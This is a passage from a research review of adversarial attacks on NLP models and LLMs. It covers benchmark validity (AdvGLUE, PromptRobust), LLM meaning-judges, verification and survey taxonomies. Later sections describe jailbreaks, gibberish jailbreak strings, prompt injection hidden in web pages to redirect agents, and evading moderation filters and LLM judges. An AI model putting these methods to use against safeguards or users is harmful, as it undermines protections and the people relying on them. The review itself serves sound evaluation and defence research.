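GPT-4 lost about 9 points on Adversarial GLUE and the specialised model lost 27. The comparison favours GPT-4, since most of the benchmark's examples were chosen because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa. Warning GPT-4 in the instructions that someone might have tampered with the text barely changed its score.

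Only 2.1% of GPT-3.5's answers and 0.2% of GPT-4's were outside the permitted options, so these answers hardly affect the averages. GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that a sentence was jumbled and made no sense, and GPT-4 sometimes labeled a review neutral when it had to choose between positive and negative. Either response may be more sensible than the expected label when the text is badly altered.

### The unchecked examples in AdvGLUE++

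Wang and colleagues conclude from the low scores on AdvGLUE++ that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are still vulnerable to strong attacks. However, they describe no check by human readers, and *An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023) says that they generated these examples "without any filtering". Human readers rejected 63% of the word-level attacks for the original AdvGLUE benchmark. If they would reject a similar share of the roughly 42,000 texts in AdvGLUE++, many of the answers counted as GPT-4's errors may be correct.

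The results on QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, make this more likely. GPT-4 scored 92.2% on the pairs in Adversarial GLUE but 23.1% on the pairs made by attacking Alpaca. A model that guessed at random would score around 50%, so GPT-4 must have given the opposite of the recorded answer most of the time. Those answers would be correct if the attacks had turned equivalent questions into different ones.

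GPT-4 and Alpaca could also share a weakness. Alpaca's makers trained it on answers from GPT-3.5, so the models may have learned some of the same patterns. Having people read a few hundred of the pairs would show which explanation is right.

*DecodingTrust* reports a 100% success rate for BERT-Attack against GPT-3.5 on one entailment set, using texts made to fool Vicuna. That rate may rest on very few texts. The rates for three other attacks in the same comparison are consistent with small samples. For example, 76.47% could be 13 of 17 texts, and 81.82% could be 9 of 11.

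Researchers still use AdvGLUE++. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), on compressed language models, measures robustness as the drop in accuracy from ordinary GLUE texts to AdvGLUE++. If a word swap has changed the right answer for a text but the label has stayed the same, a model that answers the altered text correctly will be marked wrong and look less robust.

### Altering the instruction instead of the text

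A large language model receives an instruction as well as the text to classify. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, a benchmark they first called PromptBench, left the texts alone and attacked the instruction, or prompt. One altered prompt can then spoil the answers for a whole dataset. If P is the prompt, δ the change and J the model's error, the attack looks for the permitted δ that maximises

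sum of J(answer to [P + δ, x], y) over all texts x with right answers y

The study adapted six earlier attacks, which misspell words, swap them or add irrelevant text. For a seventh, GPT-4 wrote versions of the prompt in six other languages and Google Translate turned them back into English. The seven methods produced 4,788 altered prompts for 13 datasets. The study measured the relative fall in performance, so a drop from 80% to 60% counts as 25%.

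| Change to the prompt | Average relative fall (%) |
|---|---|
| Swapped words | 31 to 33 |
| Translation from another language | 22 |
| Misspellings | 17 to 21 |
| Irrelevant added text | 11 to 12 |

The introduction to *PromptRobust* gives a higher figure for swapped words, 39%, which does not match the detailed results. Vicuna was the most fragile model, with an average fall of 69%, compared with 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. But GPT-4 was tested only on prompts made to fool ChatGPT, because attacking it directly would have cost too much, so the 8% is probably too low.

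Zhu and colleagues had five people compare 100 altered prompts with the originals, leaving out those with added text. On average, the judges found more than 85% acceptable. They seem to have been lenient, since they accepted a prompt in which "mathematical question associated with" had become "mathematical answer along with", though they rejected one that told the model to "pause between" positive and negative instead of choosing. The average also combines word swaps with misspellings and translations. Word swaps did the most damage and, judging by the earlier re-tests, are the most likely to change the meaning. A stricter test would check whether people given the altered instructions still did the right task.

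The altered prompts are meant to imitate users' mistakes. But a program chose the misspellings and swaps by running through the dataset about 100 times per prompt to find the most harmful version, and users' accidental mistakes are not selected this way. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) avoids adversarial examples for this reason, arguing that they generally differ from the unusual cases that arise in practice.

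The translated prompts are closer to ordinary variation in wording, but their 22% probably overstates the effect because Zhu and colleagues started from the three best of ten prompts of each type. A new wording would usually score lower than the best three even if nothing was wrong with it.

### Newer models on the older tests

Adversarial GLUE is still in use. *aiXamine* (2025) describes a testing service that includes 576 examples from the benchmark, the same number that Wang, Hu and colleagues used. *aiXamine* (2026) gives results for more recent models. The totals below are sums over the five tasks.

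| Model | Right answers out of 576 | All tasks (%) | MNLI only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, February 2023 | 393 | 68.2 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | 402 | 69.8 | 50.4 |
| Claude 4.5 | 412 | 71.5 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 434 | 75.3 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | 450 | 78.1 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 490 | 85.1 | 86.8 |

Progress looks surprisingly slow, and two of the newer models did much worse on MNLI than ChatGPT had. But it is unlikely that Claude 4.5 understands these sentence pairs less well than a model from early 2023. The two tests used differently worded instructions, and small differences in how a program reads the answers could also affect the scores.

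The labels also limit the scores. Crowd workers had given the expected label to only about 80% of unaltered MNLI pairs, so even a perfect reader might not score close to 100%. One altered film review in the 2025 paper begins "This casting travesty transcends our preconceived vision of the holy republic and its inhabitants". "Travesty" is criticism and "transcends" is praise, so a model could reasonably choose either label.

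Other recent tests make random changes without searching for harmful ones. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added keyboard typos to questions for GPT-5.4. In the mode where the model reasons at length before answering, its average accuracy fell by 14.7 percentage points, the largest fall among the leading systems tested. Accuracy fell most on mathematical word problems and least on yes-or-no questions. The paper concludes that reasoning makes the model more fragile, but a sample size of 100 is small for comparing two modes. The finding that typos still do harm is better supported, and it matters to users even when no one attacks the model.

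*SciTrust 2.0* (2025) found that misspellings damaged open-ended chemistry answers more than changes to words or sentences did. On multiple-choice science questions, OpenAI's o4-mini lost the least accuracy of the models tested.

Random word swaps are harder to interpret. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) used BERT to replace words in law exam questions and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still did fairly well. But BERT's suggestions need not be synonyms, and replacing "tenant" with "owner" in a legal question could change the correct answer.

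### Language models that write the attacks

A large language model can also write the altered text. It can use the whole sentence as context, so it should be less likely than a word list to supply a replacement that fits the wrong sense of a word. Researchers typically instruct it to change the target model's answer while keeping the text's meaning. In *An LLM can Fool Itself*, the same model writes the altered text and then tries to classify it.

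Asking a language model to preserve a text's meaning does not guarantee that it will. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* presents one altered review as a success, in which "you'll be rewarded with some fine acting" was changed to "you'll be advantaged with some fine acting". The reviewer's opinion is the same, but few people would write the second version.

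Attacks that use a language model still need a check that the text keeps its meaning. *An LLM can Fool Itself* filters texts by BERTScore or by the share of words changed, which it limits to 15%. Both checks come from earlier attacks, and neither can distinguish a harmless word swap from one that reverses the meaning. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), in which several language models work together on an attack, defines adversarial sentences as having to keep their original meaning, but the definition alone does not show which sentences do.

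For some tasks, the label does not depend on the wording. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), three language models rewrote true and false statements to make a lie detector reverse its verdict. They received the detector's response after each attempt and had instructions to keep the meaning and write naturally. A false statement stays false when reworded, provided the rewrite makes the same claim. Readers therefore cannot recover the label from the text the way they can with a film review, and have to judge the meaning directly. The researchers had people rate the rewrites without first removing the bad ones.

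### Language models that judge the meaning

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model whether an altered text keeps its meaning. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), on detecting AI-written text, uses GPT-4o to check 36 ways of rewriting a text to evade detectors. The average ratings for keeping the meaning ranged from 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5. Three people also examined 300 pairs of texts, and the paper reports that at least 92% of the rewrites were fluent and stayed on topic.

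The people's agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.71. Kappa shows how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.71 means they agreed about 85% of the time. But this figure measures only how often the three people agreed with each other, so it does not show whether GPT-4o agreed with them. Staying on topic is also a weaker requirement than keeping the meaning, since a rewrite can stay on topic while reversing a claim.

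Studies have measured how well such judges match people on related tasks. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong judges such as GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time about which reply in a dialogue was better. On the paper's own data, a leading commercial model was right 74.9% of the time about whether an answer was consistent with a source text. That task resembles checking a paraphrase, because both require the judge to notice when one text says something the other does not support.

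An accuracy of about 75% is too low for filtering attacks. If 40 of 100 successful rewrites keep the meaning, and the judge is right 75% of the time both about those and about the rest, it accepts 30 of the 40 that keep the meaning and 15 of the 60 that don't. A third of the accepted texts have then changed their meaning.

An attack that keeps trying until the judge accepts a text would do worse, because it searches for the judge's mistakes as well as the victim's. Morris raised the same problem with sentence encoders in 2020, and large language models are also vulnerable to it. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested language-model judges against 15 attacks and found that no model family consistently resisted them all. Models with stronger reasoning had no consistent advantage.

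A language model can still be useful for removing obviously bad texts before people read the rest. Before using the model as a judge in place of people, researchers would need to measure how well it agrees with them on the same kind of altered text, including texts that an attack selected because the model passed them.

### Who has to be deceived

Many attacks on large language models do not start from a text with a known answer. In these cases, what counts as realistic depends on who will see the attack text.

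| Attack | Who else reads the text | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an abusive post past a filter | The target, who has to understand it | The filter, or a moderator |
| Attacking a chat model directly | Usually nobody | Automatic checks by the company |
| Hiding instructions in a web page or document | Perhaps the user or the page's owner | A reader who notices, or an automatic check |

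Someone who attacks a chat model directly is attempting a jailbreak, which means getting the model to produce something its developer has tried to prevent. This attacker fits Gilmer and colleagues' category of unconstrained input, because they can submit anything and have no reader to fool. A string of characters meaningless to people can therefore be a realistic attack on a chat model, even though a meaningless film review would be a poor test of a sentiment model.

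According to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, programs that search for jailbreaks typically produce gibberish. This may be easy to detect, because a language model rates it as very improbable text. An attacker facing such a check has a reason to write naturally, but only to get past the software. The check does little against attacks in ordinary language, which people can write by hand.

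In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that a model will process for someone else, such as a web page, hoping the model will follow them instead of its user's request. The danger is greatest with agents, models that can take actions such as sending emails.

Whether the instructions have to be inconspicuous depends on how people use the agent. Someone who shares a document with the agent and also reads it may notice a strange passage. If an agent works through hundreds of pages alone, perhaps nobody will look. A realistic study would therefore observe people doing ordinary work with an agent. Readers in the earlier studies of word swaps were looking for signs of tampering, so their detection rates are weak evidence of what people would notice during ordinary work.

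An attack on content moderation has to keep the text readable to people while evading the detector. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) found that what people can read is only weakly aligned with what detectors flag, so a detector's output is a poor substitute for asking people whether a harmful message is still readable.

### Why these attacks are harder to define and evaluate

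Rando and colleagues argue that problems in research on attacks have become harder to define and solve, and that the results have become harder to evaluate. Their paper covers six areas, including jailbreaks and prompt injection.

An attack on an image classifier must limit how much it changes the picture, because the correct label depends on the picture. If the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the classifier should change its label. A jailbreak needs no such limit, because instructions for building a bomb are unacceptable whatever the user typed. The difficulty is now in judging whether the output is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Some inputs still should not count, such as a request to repeat a harmful sentence the user supplied.

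Rando and colleagues describe the earlier classification problems as having clear goals that accuracy could measure. That description fits images better than text. Accuracy was never enough to evaluate word swaps, because a swap could change the right answer. Defining success was already difficult in 2018, though the difficulty has since moved mainly from the altered input to the model's output.

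Searching for attacks has also become harder. In Mozes and colleagues' comparison, TextFooler was far better than people at fooling a sentiment model without changing the sentiment. For jailbreaks, Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than programs do. Testing a chat model with automatic attacks can therefore make it look safer than it is. Automatic word swaps had the opposite effect on sentiment models, which looked more fragile than they were.

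Scoring can overstate how often attacks succeed. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, and many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, even when it isn't. Scoring can also make a defence look better than it is if the defence filters outputs in much the same way as the judge, because both will miss the same cases. Human judges can be wrong too, since someone without expertise may be unable to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

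Prompt injection is easier to score in one respect, because researchers can check whether the agent took a specific action, such as sending an email. But the test needs a realistic set of tools and tasks, which takes a lot of work to build, so many studies simulate the environment and go back to using a language model as the judge. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to repeat.

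Rando and colleagues consider several objections, including that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images. On this view, a chat model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, while an image classifier has to answer "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat. They reply that it is hard to specify what the model must never produce, because an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.

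Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. The reply is that this may be true in general, but that models have improved little against the worst attacks. Progress against typical attacks may matter a good deal to a company worried about everyday misuse, but it is less reassuring where one successful attack could do great harm.

They recommend that researchers say whether a paper studies a real security problem or aims to advance scientific understanding, much as Gilmer and colleagues and Chen and colleagues had asked. For security, they think it can be enough to demonstrate a serious harm, even if nobody can define it precisely. For science, they prefer narrow problems with exact rules, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length. Such a limit would make attacks easier to compare, but a real attacker would have no reason to follow it.

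## How later surveys organise robustness research, 2021 to 2026

The surveys of 2019 and 2020 sorted attacks mainly by how they change a text. From 2021 on, most surveys covered the broader topic of what it means for a model to be robust and how researchers can measure and improve robustness. They treated deliberate attacks as one kind of difficult input, alongside dialects, unfamiliar subjects and users' typos. Any definition of robustness has to specify the right answer for these inputs. The first surveys' categories had not done this, and only some of the later surveys dealt with it properly.

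### One definition for attacks and ordinary change

The broadest definition comes from Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*. A model f trains on texts from one source, D, and researchers test it on texts from a different source, D′. Its robust accuracy is

share of texts x′ from D′ for which f(x′) = y′

where y′ is the right answer for x′. The difference between D and D′ may be artificial, as when an attack perturbs the texts, or natural, as when the writers use another dialect or discuss other things. For a model trained on film reviews, both TextFooler's altered reviews and ordinary restaurant reviews are tests of robustness.

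Using y′ in the formula instead of y, the original label, can change the measured accuracy. Suppose an attack alters 100 reviews that the model had classified correctly as positive or negative, and the model then changes its answer on 60. Judged by the original labels, its accuracy is 40%. But if the attack actually reversed the sentiment of 20 of those 60 reviews, and the other 80 kept their label, its accuracy is 60%.

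Most attack papers assume that y′ = y. Wang and colleagues warn that this may be false, citing the Adversarial GLUE team's results.

They also distinguish preserving the label from preserving the meaning. Some researchers deliberately make small edits that change the right answer, and a robust model should then change its answer too. Wang and colleagues recommend testing with both edits that keep the right answer and edits that change it. If a test used only the first kind, a model that ignored its input and never changed its answer would pass every time.

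*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes "obstinate" adversarial examples, in which the right answer has changed but the model still gives the old one. It cites a 2022 study by Chen, Ji and Evans, which found that adversarial training can leave models vulnerable to such examples.

A model may have one kind of robustness without the other, even though a single definition covers both. Wang and colleagues cite evidence from image recognition that robustness to artificial changes may give little or no protection against natural ones, and note that few researchers had tested this for text. A model's score under attack may therefore be a poor guide to how well it handles ordinary but unfamiliar text.

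### Four groups of remedies

Wang and colleagues group the remedies by what they change:

- The data. For example, people rewrite a positive review as a negative one with as few edits as possible. A model that trains on both versions can't rely on the words they share.
- The model and its training. Pre-training on more varied text helps, as does giving more weight to unusual or difficult examples. One method trains a model twice, and the second time emphasises the examples it found hardest.
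- Prior knowledge. Researchers who suspect that a model relies on a misleading pattern build a second model that uses only that pattern, then discourage the main model from imitating it.
- Causes. These methods try to separate the features that determine the right answer from those that merely tend to accompany it.

Several of these remedies work only if someone already knows the misleading pattern. Wang and colleagues list finding unknown weaknesses as an open problem. An attack can help because it searches for errors without a theory of what causes them, though someone still has to check that what it finds are really errors.

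### Sorting by defence

Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) that earlier surveys covered attacks at length but defences only briefly. They sort defences into three main classes.

Adversarial training trains the model on perturbed inputs. Researchers add altered texts to the training data, perturb the embeddings, or train a second network to generate the alterations. Virtual adversarial training looks for the small perturbation that most changes the model's output, so it also works on unlabelled texts. People can also write or select the examples. Zang and colleagues, for instance, hand-picked 692 valid examples from SememePSO's output for training.

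Perturbation control methods either detect altered text, and sometimes repair it, or restrict the direction of perturbations during training. A spelling corrector is one example. Another method makes several versions of the text by replacing random words with synonyms, then takes a vote among the model's answers to them. It treats the text as an attack if the winning label differs from the model's answer to the text as received.

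Certification is an attempt to prove that no permitted change to the input can alter the model's answer. Interval bound propagation, a common method, works out the range each number in the network could take. Suppose the permitted changes let one number, a, vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and another, b, from −0.1 to 0.3, and the model answers "positive" whenever 2a − b is above zero. The lowest possible result is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, so no permitted change can alter the answer. In a deep network the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify a model that is robust.

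Goyal and colleagues find weaknesses in all three kinds of defence. Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of attack a model has seen, detection methods mostly assume misspellings or synonym swaps, and certification does not yet work on large networks. The tests are also narrow, since 11 of the 15 certification methods they summarise were tested on sentiment analysis, where bad word swaps do less harm than in entailment.

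### What a proof about text covers

For images, a proof of robustness usually covers every point within a small distance ε of the original. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* why such proofs are less useful for text. They wanted to verify a small network that recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, since some laws require chatbots to answer honestly. A sentence encoder turned each question into 384 numbers, which the network classified.

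The largest ε they could verify was 0.001, but the closest sentences in the dataset were about 0.05 apart. Such a proof rules out errors on nearby lists of numbers, but it probably covers no sentence except the original.

Casadio and colleagues therefore drew boxes around groups of relevant questions. The network classified 95% to 96% of the test sentences correctly, including every relevant question inside the boxes, but the verifier could not prove any box safe in any of the 35 set-ups they tried. When they reduced the 384 numbers to 30, it verified two boxes, one of six questions and one of three. The questions in each box were almost identical, such as "who am i chatting with?" and "who am i chatting iwth?"

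These failures do not show that the network was easy to fool. The verifier may have been too imprecise for so many dimensions, and even a real error inside a box might occur at a point that matches no sentence.

The follow-up *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between regions of numbers and the meanings of sentences. Smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer new sentences. By drawing each region around a sentence and several rewrites of it, the researchers made regions that were easier to verify and contained more new sentences.

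But the rewrites have to keep the meaning. The language model Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. If a region includes that sentence, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it. So verification, which was meant to avoid the endless search for new attacks, still depends on someone checking what the sentences mean. Casadio and colleagues recommend using human evaluation as well as similarity scores to improve the rewrites.

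### Shortcuts as a common cause

Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, ask why models lack robustness in the first place. Their main answer is that models learn shortcuts, patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. They describe four kinds:

- particular words, as when an entailment model answers "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "never";
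- overlap, as when it answers that a hypothesis follows because the two sentences share most of their words;
- position, as when a model looks for answers in the part of a passage where they usually occur;
- style, as when it associates a way of writing with a label.

The HANS test set targets the overlap shortcut. For example, "The lawyer was called by the doctor" contains every word of "The lawyer called the doctor" but does not imply it. The same shortcut helps explain why Jia and Liang's added sentences worked so well.

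One remedy first trains a model b that uses only the shortcut, then combines its probabilities with those of the main model p during training:

combined prediction = softmax(log p + log b)

Suppose the shortcut model assigns 90% to "contradiction" and 10% to "entailment", and the main model assigns 50% to each. The combined prediction is still 90% to 10%. If "contradiction" is right, the error is small and the main model learns little from the example. If "entailment" is right, the error is large, so the main model learns most from the cases where the shortcut fails.

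Such remedies have had limited success. Du and colleagues report that a BERT model trained on MNLI with these remedies still scored below 70% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-3, prompted with a few examples, usually did better than BERT or RoBERTa on this kind of test, but it too did much worse when word overlap suggested the wrong answer. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, extend the subject to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

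Du and colleagues treat adversarial attacks as one way to detect shortcuts, and mention a study that used TextFooler to do this. The method works only if TextFooler's word swaps leave the correct answer unchanged.

### TextFooler in three schemes

Putting the same attack through three of these schemes shows what each is useful for.

| Survey | Where TextFooler belongs | What this reveals |
|---|---|---|
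| Wang and colleagues | Changes words directly, not embeddings; assumes the label and the meaning stay the same | Which assumptions need checking |
| Goyal and colleagues | Word-level; attacks important words first | Which defences might work |
| Li and colleagues | Grey-box; substitutes words | What the attacker needs to see |

When "girl" replaces "kid" in the earlier entailment example, the label that Wang and colleagues call y′ becomes "neutral". But their table puts the whole attack in one place, so it can't show how many of the attack's outputs have this problem.

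Goyal and colleagues' scheme suggests that a spelling checker would be useless here, while methods that group or vote over synonyms might help.

Li and colleagues call an attack "grey-box" if it needs the model's confidence scores but not its internals. Most earlier surveys would call it black-box. The extra category is useful because many real services return only a decision, and TextFooler needs the confidence scores too.

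The other two surveys describe this part of the attack less accurately. Wang and colleagues list TextFooler among white-box methods at one point. Goyal and colleagues say that attacks of its type select words by attention scores, but TextFooler does not use these scores, which are internal to the model.

Even the definition of "attack success rate" varies between surveys. In the earlier film review example, the rate was 128/157, or 81.5%. Li and colleagues divide by the whole test set, here all 200 reviews, which gives 64%. Goyal and colleagues divide by the number of adversarial samples generated, which could mean one per review or every version the attack tried. The second reading would give a far lower rate. A reader comparing rates across papers needs to check the denominator as well as the constraints.

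### What surveys of large language models keep and add

Surveys of large language models cover many more kinds of failure. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) lists seven dimensions of robustness: adversarial attacks, unfamiliar data, rewordings of the prompt, noisy input, consistent and accurate output, fairness under pressure, and the demands of particular tasks, such as logical reasoning. It still divides attacks by unit of text and by access to the model, and it adds jailbreaks.

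They acknowledge that the dimensions overlap. A misspelling counts as noise if a user makes it by accident and as an attack if someone chooses it to cause an error. The RobTest results on typos are a good reason to treat noise and attacks separately.

*Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides the research into three main categories: adversarial robustness, robustness to unfamiliar data, and evaluation. It covers hallucination, methods that adapt a model by training only a few of its parameters, and the way a model generates its answer. It also counts long prompts as adversarial input, which stretches the term, since someone who pastes a long contract into a chat window is not attacking the model.

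Their formal definition looks for the model that does best under the worst permitted change to the input. In simplified form, it minimises

error on X + α × error on X′ + β × difference between the model's behaviour on X and X′

where X is the original input, X′ is the altered one, and α and β set the weight of each part. The definition allows the right answer to differ between the two inputs. In that case the last two parts conflict, because the second rewards the model for changing its answer and the third penalises it. Setting β to zero would avoid the conflict, but first someone has to know which alterations changed the answer. For adversarial inputs, Zhang and colleagues simply assume that it stays the same.

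Surveys focused on security have moved furthest from the early schemes. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) covers jailbreaks and prompt injection first and leaves earlier attacks on language models to a late subsection. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, 2024), since extended to cover work through 2026, sorts attacks by how they are produced, not by whether they change characters, words or sentences, as early schemes did. This suits jailbreaks, which usually have no original text to change. The six families include attacks that people write, attacks that a program optimises, attacks by autonomous AI agents, and attacks that exploit a model's reasoning.

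Researchers now study sensitivity to prompt wording as a subject in its own right. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested current models on rewordings and typos meant to keep the meaning. These accounted for up to half of the variation in a model's performance, and a single change altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. This matters even without an attacker, because a company choosing between two models could pick a different one after rewording the test.

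### Which surveys took up the critiques

The table compares the six surveys that cover robustness most broadly. For surveys with numbered references, it lists the highest reference number cited in the text, which is a minimum for the number of works covered. A dash means the references are not numbered.

| Survey | Published | References | Main axes | Human checks of altered texts | Critiques of 2020 to 2023 |
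|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2021 | – | Artificial or natural change; how to find failures; remedies | Cited in general, not for each attack | Taken up |
| Goyal and colleagues | 2022, revised 2023 | At least 176 | Class of defence | Listed as a metric, without results | Partly |
| Du and colleagues | 2022, revised 2023 | At least 55 | Kinds of shortcut, detection, causes, remedies | None | Not taken up |
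| Li and colleagues | 2023 | – | Attacks, new domains, dataset biases | None | Partly |
| Kumar and Mishra | 2025 | – | Seven dimensions of robustness | Not part of the scheme | Not in the account of attacks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | At least 240 | Adversarial input, unfamiliar data, evaluation | Not part of the scheme | Not in the account of attacks |

Wang, Wang and colleagues tried in 2019 to rank attacks by their published success rates. The four surveys from 2021 to 2023 do not, which is an improvement, but some of them repeat other claims that the re-tests had undermined.

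Wang and colleagues take up the critiques most directly, citing both Morris and colleagues and the Adversarial GLUE team to challenge the assumption that labels stay the same when the text is changed. Goyal and colleagues describe Xu and colleagues' *Elephant in the Room* as a framework for judging attacks, but leave out its conclusion that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment. They do say the field lacks good ways to evaluate how natural and noticeable the changes are.

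Du and colleagues recommend Adversarial GLUE as a benchmark but do not mention that its makers discarded around 90% of the examples they generated. They also describe adversarial changes as "small and often imperceptible", which is true of images but seldom of swapped words. In 2025, Kumar and Mishra similarly say that perturbations are often designed to be imperceptible or to seem plausible in meaning, but this does not show that the attacks achieve either aim. Two years earlier, Dyrmishi and colleagues had complained that the literature neglected human perception as a criterion.

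Li and colleagues discuss realism at greater length. They warn that attacks can produce rare, unnatural text, so robustness to them "may not be a good proxy for realistic scenarios". They also recognise that an attack may change the right answer, but they attribute this to methods that use gradients. The re-tests had found the same problem in TextFooler, which does not use gradients.

They still consider unnatural text important in three situations: when an error could be disastrous, when a model is so widely used that nobody can foresee its inputs, and when attackers are determined enough to look for rare failures. The third fits spam and abuse, where the attacker gains something from the error. Their example of the second is Facebook's translation of an Arabic "good morning" as "attack it", which led to the user's arrest. But "good morning" is natural text, so the case is a better argument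 for testing models on ordinary language than on strange sentences.
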